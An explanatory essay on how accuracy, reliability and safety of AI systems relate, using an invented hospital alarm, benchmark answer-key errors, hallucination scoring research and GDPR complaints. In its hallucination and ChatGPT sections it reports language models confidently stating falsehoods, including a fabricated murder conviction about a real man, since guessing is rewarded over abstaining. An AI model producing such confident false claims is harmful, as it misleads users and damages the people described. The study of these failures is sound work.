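# Accuracy and reliability of AI systems and how they relate to safety

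## Background: trustworthy AI and the example used throughout

Governments, standards bodies and expert groups expect trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be accurate and reliable. An accurate system gives answers close to the truth. A reliable system does its job without failure for a given time and under given conditions. Most of these bodies also tie both properties to safety: a safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. A machine that gets things wrong or breaks down can hurt someone, but the connection between the three properties is looser than this suggests, partly because the words have several meanings and partly because a system can have one property and lack another.

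### Trustworthiness frameworks

A trustworthiness framework is a document that lists and defines the properties a system should have before people rely on it, and usually advises on how to achieve or check them. Some frameworks come from standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish joint vocabularies and technical reports prepared by committees of experts from their member countries. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology in general, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. "Verifiable" here means that someone can measure the property or demonstrate it with objective evidence. The vocabulary names fifteen characteristics that may count towards trustworthiness, including accuracy, reliability and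 safety. Which ones matter depends on the product and the sector.

Governments and their advisers have also published frameworks for trustworthy AI. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, covers the subject in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. The chapter lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and "safe" second. In Europe, a High-Level Expert Group wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). One of its seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety", which includes accuracy and reliability.

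The lists change for both technical and non-technical reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House ordered a revision of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The new title replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

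*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) traces how the expert group's requirements became part of the EU AI Act, which makes them binding for high-risk systems, meaning those whose intended purpose affects people's safety or rights. Standards are meant to fill in the detail. According to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing an "AI trustworthiness framework" at the Commission's request, to help companies obtain a presumption that their high-risk systems conform to the law. The drafters have not finished dividing up the subject. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a part covering both accuracy and robustness, with a draft dated January 2027. DIN also records that work on a separate part, on accuracy alone, began on August 4, 2026.

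Accuracy, reliability and safety appear on nearly every list of what makes AI trustworthy, for much the same reason. NIST says that deploying systems that are inaccurate, unreliable or poor at handling data and settings beyond their training creates and increases risk. The European expert group goes further, saying that systems must be safe, with a fallback plan, and also accurate, reliable and reproducible (able to give the same result when someone repeats the test). It calls this "the only way" to minimise and prevent unintentional harm. That claim makes accuracy and reliability necessary for avoiding harm, but not sufficient.

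Another, more ordinary reason is probably that engineers had defined accuracy, reliability and safety long before anyone wrote a framework for AI. ISO and IEC took the characteristics in their vocabulary from existing standards. Accuracy and reliability can also be expressed as numbers, which suits a notion of trustworthiness that depends on verification. NIST warns against treating the characteristics separately, because trustworthiness is only as strong as the weakest of them and improving one may weaken another.

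### The hospital alarm

An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. A hospital uses software to watch for a dangerous infection. In one month the software checks 10,000 patients once each, of whom 200 have the infection and 9,800 do not. The hospital is comparing two alarms. Alarm A sounds for 160 of the 200 infected patients and, wrongly, for 490 of the 9,800 others. Alarm B never sounds.

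| | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, alarm sounds | 160 | 0 |
| Infected, alarm silent | 40 | 200 |
| Not infected, alarm sounds | 490 | 0 |
| Not infected, alarm silent | 9,310 | 9,800 |

No hospital would knowingly buy Alarm B, but it is a useful example because one of the most common scores in machine learning ranks it above Alarm A.

### Models, systems and intended use

Alarm A contains a model. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, a model is the program that turns inputs into outputs. This one takes a patient's temperature, heart rate and blood results and estimates how probable the infection is. To use that estimate, the hospital also needs a feed from the patient records, a threshold above which the alarm sounds, a pager for the nurse and a set of instructions. The model and these other parts together make up the system.

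*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between models and systems. It describes a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to form an application that people can use. Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, likewise states that models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own.

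The distinction matters legally because laws such as the AI Act are meant to give model providers and system providers different duties. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes better definitions partly for this reason. It adds that the word "model" fits badly, because the word comes from the idea of representing something in the world, and today's large language models (programs that learn from text and produce it) are not obviously models of anything.

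The difference between the model and the alarm also matters for measurement, because a good score for the model does not guarantee a good score for the alarm. If the hospital lowers the threshold at which Alarm A sounds, the alarm will probably catch more infections and disturb more nurses unnecessarily, even though the model has not changed. Ferrario and Hatherley, who study how users lose their grip on a system when it changes, therefore consider changes in data pipelines, thresholds, interfaces and oversight routines as well as new versions of the model.

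A system also has an intended use. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page with the AI Act's legal definitions, defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The evidence for it is what the provider has written in the instructions, technical documentation and sales materials, including brochures. The Act uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. If the makers of Alarm A designed it for adults and a short-staffed children's ward switches it on, that misuse is easy to foresee. Young children's hearts normally beat faster than adults', so the alarm may wrongly flag healthy children as sick.

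Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that developers write such limits down as an "operational design domain". The term comes from automated driving and means a description of the specific conditions in which a system should behave properly. For the alarm, this might be a page specifying adult wards, particular thermometers, and blood results no more than a day old. Nobody has such a description for a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost any task, and Khlaaf argues that without one, the number of possible applications makes the risk intractable to evaluate.

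### Failure, hazard, harm and validation

A failure is an event in which a system does not deliver the service its users require. Khlaaf, following an international vocabulary for software engineering, distinguishes a failure from an error and a fault. Suppose a programmer assumes that every thermometer in the hospital reports in Celsius. The mistaken assumption is an error. The line of code based on it is a fault, which can remain in the software for years without consequence. The failure occurs when one ward installs thermometers that report in Fahrenheit and the alarm begins to flag every patient there.

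A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, and harm is the resulting injury or damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), gives the shortest definition of a hazard, "potential source of harm". In the hospital, a silent alarm at an infected patient's bed is a hazard. Whether harm follows depends on the surroundings. If a doctor examines every patient on the ward each morning, someone may well find the infection anyway. But the patient may die if the staff have stopped checking for infections because they rely on the alarm.

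Risk combines the probability that a hazard occurs with the severity of the result. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is a language model producing biased text that disproportionately harms or benefits particular groups. Khlaaf rates the severity of this risk as "critical" and its likelihood as "occasional", which on the scale used means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

Failures and hazards are not always the same events. Alarm A stays silent for 40 infected patients in the month even if all its parts work. Those silences are hazards, but whether they are also failures depends on what the hospital required of the alarm when it bought it. People in a hospital know roughly which events to fear. This is less clear for the most advanced AI models, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats the question of which hazardous events developers should look for as an open problem.

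Validation means showing, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use or application, a definition NIST takes from ISO's quality-management vocabulary. Even very good results from adult wards do not validate Alarm A for children. Engineers distinguish validation from verification, which means checking that a system does what its written specification demands. Bengio and colleagues summarize validation as the builder's question "did I build the right system?" and verification as "did I build the system right?"

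Alarm B shows how much the answers can differ. If a specification required only that the alarm never sound for a patient without the infection, Alarm B would meet it. An engineer could verify this in an afternoon, but the hospital would still get no warning about any of its 200 infected patients.

Tests need the same scrutiny. Bengio and colleagues define the validity of a test as how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a hospital judged its alarms by counting complaints about noise, the test would have very low validity and would rank Alarm B first.

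### Words from four fields

Much of the confusion over this vocabulary arises because its terms come from different fields. In measurement science, accuracy is closeness to a true value. In data protection law, it is an organisation's duty to keep correct records about people. In machine learning, it is often just the share of test cases that a model gets right. Reliability engineering contributed the idea of reliability as performance without failure over a stated time. Where fields differed, ISO and IEC sometimes kept both definitions. They define reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results" for cybersecurity, and as performance without failure over a stated time for systems. Translation adds to the confusion, since the French title of ISO/IEC's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) translates "trustworthiness" as *fiabilité*, the usual French word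 for reliability. Bengio and colleagues warn in their own glossary that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent, and Khlaaf makes the same complaint about "failure", "error" and "fault".

If a salesman tells the hospital's board that an alarm is accurate and reliable, he could mean several things, and the board may well conclude that the alarm is safe. Three questions need separate answers: what each word means, how real systems can have some of these properties without the others, and whether a system that is both accurate and reliable is therefore safe.

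## Output accuracy: how close a system's answers are to the truth

Output accuracy is how close a system's outputs are to "the true values or the values accepted as being true", a phrase NIST takes from ISO/IEC's vocabulary. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this "statistical accuracy" in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), to distinguish it from an organisation's legal duty to hold correct data about people.

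The words "accepted as being true" matter because a tester can rarely compare an output with the truth directly. Instead, the tester compares it with a reference answer that somebody, such as a laboratory or a person paid to label examples, has accepted as true. An accuracy figure therefore measures agreement with the reference answers and can be no more reliable than they are.

### Trueness and precision

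ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to the accepted reference value. A method with good trueness has little systematic error. Precision is how close the results are to one another, whether or not they are near the reference value.

Suppose a patient's temperature is 39.0°C and a nurse takes it four times with an oral thermometer and four times with an ear thermometer.

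| | Readings (°C) | Average | Systematic error | Scatter (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 38.4, 38.5, 38.5, 38.6 | 38.5 | −0.5 | 0.07 |
| Ear | 38.4, 38.7, 39.3, 39.6 | 39.0 | 0 | 0.47 |

The oral thermometer is precise but has a systematic error, while the ear thermometer is true but its readings scatter. The average squared error equals the systematic error squared plus the scatter squared, which is about 0.26 for the oral thermometer and 0.23 for the ear thermometer. A single reading from either is therefore typically off by about half a degree.

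Averaging several readings helps with the ear thermometer but not with the oral one, which needs a half-degree correction. If the hospital treats anything above 38.8°C as a fever, the oral thermometer misses this patient's fever all four times and the ear thermometer misses it twice. Similarly, averaging ten of a model's estimates of the same number reduces scatter but doesn't remove an error that appears in every estimate.

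### Why one figure misleads when cases are rare

The hospital alarm either sounds or stays silent, so its accuracy is the share of patients it classifies correctly. Alarm A correctly classifies 160 infected and 9,310 uninfected patients, so it is 94.7% accurate. Alarm B never sounds, so it correctly classifies all 9,800 uninfected patients and is 98% accurate.

The ICO gives a similar example. If 90% of emails are spam, a filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate, even though no genuine email gets through. The regulator concludes that overall statistical accuracy is "not a particularly useful measure" and recommends measures that separate false positives (a healthy patient is flagged as infected) from false negatives (an infected patient is missed).

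| Measure | Definition | Alarm A | Alarm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all patients the alarm gets right | 94.7% | 98% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of infected patients for whom it sounds | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of uninfected patients for whom it stays silent | 95% | 100% |
| Precision | Share of its soundings that are correct | 24.6% (160 of 650) | None, as it never sounds |

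In this table, "precision" means the share of positive results that are correct, which is how machine learning engineers use the word. Laboratory scientists use it to describe how little repeated measurements scatter, so the two groups can agree that an alarm should be precise and mean different things.

Alarm A is informative even though three out of four of its soundings are false. When it sounds, the probability that a patient has the infection rises about twelvefold, from the base rate of 2% to 24.6%. When it stays silent, the probability drops to 0.4% (40 of 9,350 patients). The nurse learns nothing from Alarm B's silence.

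The reason accuracy ranks the alarms the wrong way round is that it weights each kind of patient by how common they are:

accuracy = (sensitivity × share infected) + (specificity × share not infected)

Alarm A's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.947, with sensitivity given a weight of only 2%. If the alarm caught all 40 patients it now misses, its accuracy would rise by 0.4 percentage points and remain below Alarm B's. Preventing 40 false alarms would raise it by the same amount. Hospitals do not value these two improvements equally, and people affected by other systems also care more about some errors than others. In another of the ICO's examples, a program that filters job applications can lead to a wasted interview by passing an unqualified applicant, or deny a qualified applicant the chance of a job.

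Precision and accuracy also depend on the mix of patients in the test. Suppose the maker of Alarm A tests it on 5,000 infected and 5,000 uninfected patients, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before. Its precision is now 94%, since 4,000 of its 4,250 alarms are correct, while its accuracy has fallen to 87.5%. A hospital that relied on the 94% figure would be surprised to find that most of the alarms on its own wards were false. For this sort of reason, NIST asks for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. It also asks testers to consider how people and the system perform together. For example, a nurse who looks at each patient before calling a doctor may rule out many of the 490 false alarms.

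Even sensitivity is an average over different people. Suppose 150 of the 200 infected patients are under 70 and 50 are older. Older people often run less of a fever, so the alarm might sound for 135 of the younger patients (90%) but only 25 of the older ones (50%). The overall figure is still 80%. NIST therefore suggests splitting results by segments of the data, though smaller groups give less precise estimates. With only 50 older patients, chance alone could easily move the 50% by 14 points in either direction, so the hospital would want more cases before relying on it.

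### When the reference answer is wrong

All these figures are accurate only if the hospital knows who was infected. It probably relies on a laboratory test, such as growing bacteria from a blood sample, and such tests miss some infections. Suppose 50 of the 490 patients in the false-alarm column really had an infection that the laboratory missed. Alarm A then caught 210 of 250 infected patients instead of 160 of 200. Its sensitivity is 84% and its precision 32.3%, although its output is unchanged.

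Some tasks may have no objectively correct answer. The ICO's example is deciding whether a social media post is offensive. Developers often have several people label each post and use the majority view as the reference answer. A system that always matches the majority then scores 100%, even on posts where a third of the labellers disagreed. The ICO warns that people may think such a system is highly accurate when it reflects the average opinion of its labellers "rather than objective truth".

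Answer keys can also contain plain mistakes. Some of the best-documented are in tests of AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline and must follow a written company policy. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, checked the tasks against that policy and found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one key, the agent was supposed to send a $150 voucher to a passenger whose flight was late, although the policy allowed this only for passengers who changed or cancelled their booking. In another, the passenger was charged for two bags that should have been free. Several keys listed only one sequence of steps where the policy allowed others, so an agent could fail for updating the passenger's details before updating the flight.

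Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such flaws capped scores on the airline tasks at roughly 70%. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions were too vague, as when a customer wants to pay with "the credit card" and has two on file. After they had corrected the keys and clarified the instructions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 45.3% to 78.9%. The ranking changed as well:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
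|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

A buyer going by the original scores would have ranked GPT-5 last of the three. The clearer instructions will also have helped GPT-5, so it is hard to say how much of its gain came from the keys alone.

A wrong answer key can distort other measurements as well as accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests on the 26 airline tasks without known errors and compared the results with those on all 50. On the 26 tasks, accuracy was higher and the agents' stated confidence matched their results better. An agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

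The problem remains in a later version of the benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. The remaining two cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly reported $708. The answer key required 1,628, which included the cancelled flights, so the agent failed despite completing every other step correctly.

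Errors of this kind make systems look worse than they are, and are probably easier to notice, because a developer whose agent fails has a reason to check the answer key. An audit procedure in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) has people or models read the records of failed runs and decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Because it covers only failed runs, it cannot reveal runs that passed but should have failed. Such runs do occur. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, reports that a flaw in the scoring had inflated the scores of some models, while invalid tasks, a separate problem, had held down the scores of strong models.

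τ-bench is not unusual. In BIRD, a benchmark for turning plain-language questions into database queries, *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks, of which 68, or 34%, were faulty. The benchmark's makers released an update in November 2025 that left 47 of the 68 unchanged. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) puts the share higher, with corrections to 48 out of 100 sampled tasks, 41 of them in the reference query itself. The gap between 34% and 48% is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, so the two audits probably applied different standards of what counts as a fault. By either count, a difference of a few points between two systems on the uncorrected benchmark says little about which is better.

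### Right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Unlike the alarm, a system that writes text can decline to answer, which testers call abstaining. Each question can then result in a correct answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. Accuracy, the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

Suppose a hospital tries two chatbots on 100 questions about drug doses, and each answers 60 correctly. Chatbot C gets the other 40 wrong, while chatbot D gets 5 wrong and declines to answer the remaining 35. Both are 60% accurate, but C gives a wrong answer eight times as often. A nurse who acts on an answer from D will be right 92% of the time (60 of 65), against 60% for C.

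Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, shows that a model with higher accuracy can also give far more wrong answers. The paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini was therefore more accurate, with about 200 more right answers than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave about 2,400 more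 wrong ones.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a system as accurate if it never makes a false claim, however often it abstains. A chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" would be perfectly accurate by this definition, although its accuracy would be 0% by the usual one.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a system that never gives a false answer must abstain on some questions that people who trust its accuracy can answer. Take a system that judges whether computer programs eventually stop. A programmer can write a program that consults the system about the program itself, then runs for ever if the verdict is "it stops" and stops otherwise. Either verdict would be false, so an accurate system has to abstain, and the program then stops. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can use this reasoning to prove that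 the program stops, but the system can never give that answer. The proof adapts the work of Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of logic and computation. It holds for strict definitions, and Panigrahy and Sharan accept that it may not hold for looser ones.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Language models could decline to answer more often than they do. Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two causes, one in each main stage of training.

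The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of it. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the collection contains none. Their proof turns the model into a judge of true and false statements. Take a mixture of which half consists of true statements from the training text and half of random false ones, and let *E* be the number of possible false statements. Count the model as judging a statement true if it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*. Each false statement makes up 1/(2*E*) of the mixture. If the model wrongly judges one to be true, it also writes that statement with a probability above 1/*E*, more than twice the statement's share of the mixture. The full result is:

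share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of the mixture it misjudges) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than *E*, and δ, which pretraining tends to keep small, measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. So a model that cannot tell true from false on some subject will write falsehoods about it. Birthdays are a good example, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects people to dates. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Countries' capitals appear often in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong.

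The second cause is how developers score and select models during later training, which is supposed to remove such errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average by guessing, which is better than abstaining however small *p* is. A student faces the same incentive in an exam without negative marking. In a sample of ten influential benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues found that nine scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

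They propose an old remedy, a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and a blank scores zero, then a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants answers only above a confidence threshold *t* should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*).

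| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 60% confidence | Average score for a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per 100 questions on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores −56.2. Both scores are below zero, which is what a model that never answered would get. GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.08 points.

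Penalties for wrong answers usually appear only in the scoring, where the model cannot take them into account. Kalai and colleagues want the examiner to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A good model could then guess freely when mistakes carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They would build this into the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised tests for hallucination, because developers focus most on the main ones. *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary by OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. It also says that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

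### Objections to the guessing argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that a model cannot detect when it lacks knowledge. If so, better scoring would teach it to produce "I don't know" in contexts like those where its training data had such replies, but it still couldn't tell whether its answer would have been false.

On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini evidently abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers would earn credit, it attempted almost every question and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. It answered an extra 62% of the questions but gained fewer than 6 points, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right. The comparison is rough because it uses two separate runs. Before that instruction, the model was right on only 43% of the questions it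 chose to answer, so any sense it has of its own ignorance is poor.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) raises a narrower objection about how much a change in scoring can achieve. It points out that benchmarks mainly affect which finished models developers release. They affect training only where developers also use them as training material, and they do not replace training for honesty. The paper also finds the argument stronger for multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options scores a quarter of a point on average. On an open question, a blind guess scores almost nothing, so guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

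It is also uncertain how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but do not separate their effects by experiment. If missing knowledge is the main cause, new scoring rules may help less than hoped.

It is unclear whether developers can train models to respond to a stated penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), training with one fixed penalty gives a model one fixed attitude to risk, which will not suit every user. An earlier attempt to train a model on different confidence targets failed to make its behaviour vary with the target. The paper proposes a training method meant to overcome this.

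Kalai and colleagues concede that people who use a chatbot rarely say how sure they want it to be, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1987", and that a single penalty treats all mistakes as equally serious.

### Factual accuracy in 2026

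In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, without mentioning any penalty. They then added a check in which each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If it judged that they did not, its reply became "I don't know". The error rates below are calculated from the scores they report with and without a one-point penalty, and rounding may put them off by a percentage point.

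| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro was far more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5, but the two gave wrong answers about equally often because Claude abstained on a third of the questions and Gemini on almost none. Kalai and colleagues used default settings throughout and warn that the figures are not a controlled comparison between models.

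The check cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two-thirds and lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points. All four models lost accuracy with the check, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have left it out. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in each question, the versions with the check scored higher for every model at every penalty they tried, including zero. With no penalty, the check picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining. But the models answered far too often when the penalty for mistakes was high. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

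A result from April 2026 again showed high accuracy alongside frequent false answers. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 scored 57% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, the highest accuracy any model had reached on it. On the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten instead of abstaining, so it answered a little under 40% of all the questions incorrectly.

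## Data accuracy: the duty to keep personal data correct

Data protection law has its own notion of accuracy, which concerns the information an organisation holds or produces about a particular person. A company may therefore break this law if its chatbot gets a living person's date of birth wrong, but not if it gets the date of a battle wrong.

The main such law in Europe is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct, without delay, any data that are inaccurate for the purposes of their work with the data. Article 16 lets people demand that an organisation correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay, and fill in incomplete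 data. The UK kept both rules when it left the EU.

Suppose the hospital has recorded a patient's year of birth as 1947 instead of 1974. She can have it corrected even if the hospital's other 9,999 records are perfect. The duty applies to each person separately, so the hospital cannot defend the error by citing its average accuracy.

### Correct records and correct outputs

The ICO treats the accuracy of an AI system's outputs mainly as a matter of fairness, which is a separate legal principle from data accuracy. An organisation that uses AI to infer things about people needs a system that is right often enough for the purpose. The duty to keep data correct applies to all personal data, including any the system produces, but the ICO does not take this to mean that the system must always be right.

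Its reasoning is that many outputs are "statistically informed guesses" about a person, not facts. An organisation should label them as guesses in its records and note where the data came from and which system made the inference. If the data turn out to be wrong, or the system flawed, the records should show that too. If a wrong inference may affect someone, they can ask the organisation to add information that counters it.

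The hospital alarm shows why the label matters. A patient recovering from surgery may have a fever and a fast pulse without having the infection, so Alarm A can sound even though every reading in her record is correct. If the hospital then writes "infected" in her record, the entry is false, whereas an entry saying that Alarm A estimated a 25% probability of infection at nine o'clock stays true even if the laboratory finds no infection.

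Credit scoring raises the same problem. The Austrian credit agency CRIF bases most people's scores on a few details such as address, age and gender, according to the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of noyb, a non-profit in Vienna that brings data protection cases. These details can all be correct even when the score is badly wrong about a person's finances. noyb has collected more than 28,000 scores from over 2,400 people to compare with their actual finances.

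Wrong records can leave a system's overall score almost unchanged. Suppose the laboratory swaps the blood results of two patients, one infected and one not. Alarm A would have been right about both and is now wrong about both. It classifies 9,468 of the 10,000 patients correctly instead of 9,470, so its accuracy falls from 94.70% to 94.68%. That drop is easy to overlook, but both patients now have false records, and the alarm has missed the infection in one of them.

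This guidance may change. The ICO put it under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on June 19, 2025.

### Two complaints about ChatGPT

The ICO's labels suit a system that produces a score or a category, but a chatbot usually presents its guesses about people in the same confident prose as everything else it writes.

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure who had asked ChatGPT for his own birthday. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that the chatbot repeatedly gave him incorrect information instead of saying that it did not have the data. According to noyb, OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the date and told him that correction was not possible.

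noyb (2025) filed a second complaint in March 2025, this time with the Norwegian authority, Datatilsynet. A Norwegian man had asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. The reply, which noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes, presented him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. None of this had happened, but the story gave the correct name of his home town and the correct number and sex of his children. Those details would make it more believable to anyone who knew him slightly. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results, and suggests a fine.

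### Why a model is harder to correct than a database

A clerk can correct a birth date in a database by finding the person's row and overwriting one field. Every later query returns the new date, and the clerk can check the correction by looking at the row. The organisation may also need to update copies and revisit past decisions, but it can at least list them.

A language model has no such row. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until they predict text well. Each weight affects statements on many subjects, and whatever the model has learned about one person is spread over many weights. When a user asks about that person, the model generates a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so asking again may produce a different answer. If a model gives a different birthday each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did, it is probably guessing rather than repeating a stored wrong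 date that could be overwritten. Corrections are also harder to check, because the provider cannot read the answer off the weights and has to test the model with many questions instead.

OpenAI described two remedies to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the company tries to correct the error with further targeted training where possible. Otherwise it adds a filter that keeps the information out of ChatGPT's replies.

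A filter is quick to add and doesn't change the model, but it suppresses information without correcting it. A public figure who wants ChatGPT to give his real birthday may find that it gives none. A filter may also miss a misspelt name or a question that describes the person without naming him, while one that looks only for the name will affect everyone who shares it. noyb objects that OpenAI can block data only on certain prompts and that the false information stays in the system.

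Further training changes the model itself, but it is hard to predict how far the change will spread. The model may give the right answer to one wording of a question and the old answer to another, or begin to make new mistakes about other people. Model editing tries to avoid this by changing only a small set of weights, often those that seem to matter most for a particular fact. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested it under more realistic conditions and found a success rate of 38.5%, against about 96% in earlier reports. One reason for the gap was that earlier testers had fed the model the correct words of the answer as it went along, so one wrong word could not lead to others. The methods also broke down after about 1,000 successive edits, a number that a service with hundreds of millions of users might reach fairly soon.

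Another approach, retrieval, bypasses the weights. When the user asks a question, the system searches the web or a database, and the model bases its reply on the results. If someone corrects the source, later replies should reflect the correction. Retrieval seems to have stopped ChatGPT from calling the Norwegian man a murderer. According to noyb, the claim disappeared after OpenAI had ChatGPT search the internet when users ask who someone is. But the method depends on the system running a search and finding a good source. An incorrect newspaper article can produce an incorrect reply, and if the web has nothing on a person, the model may go back to guessing.

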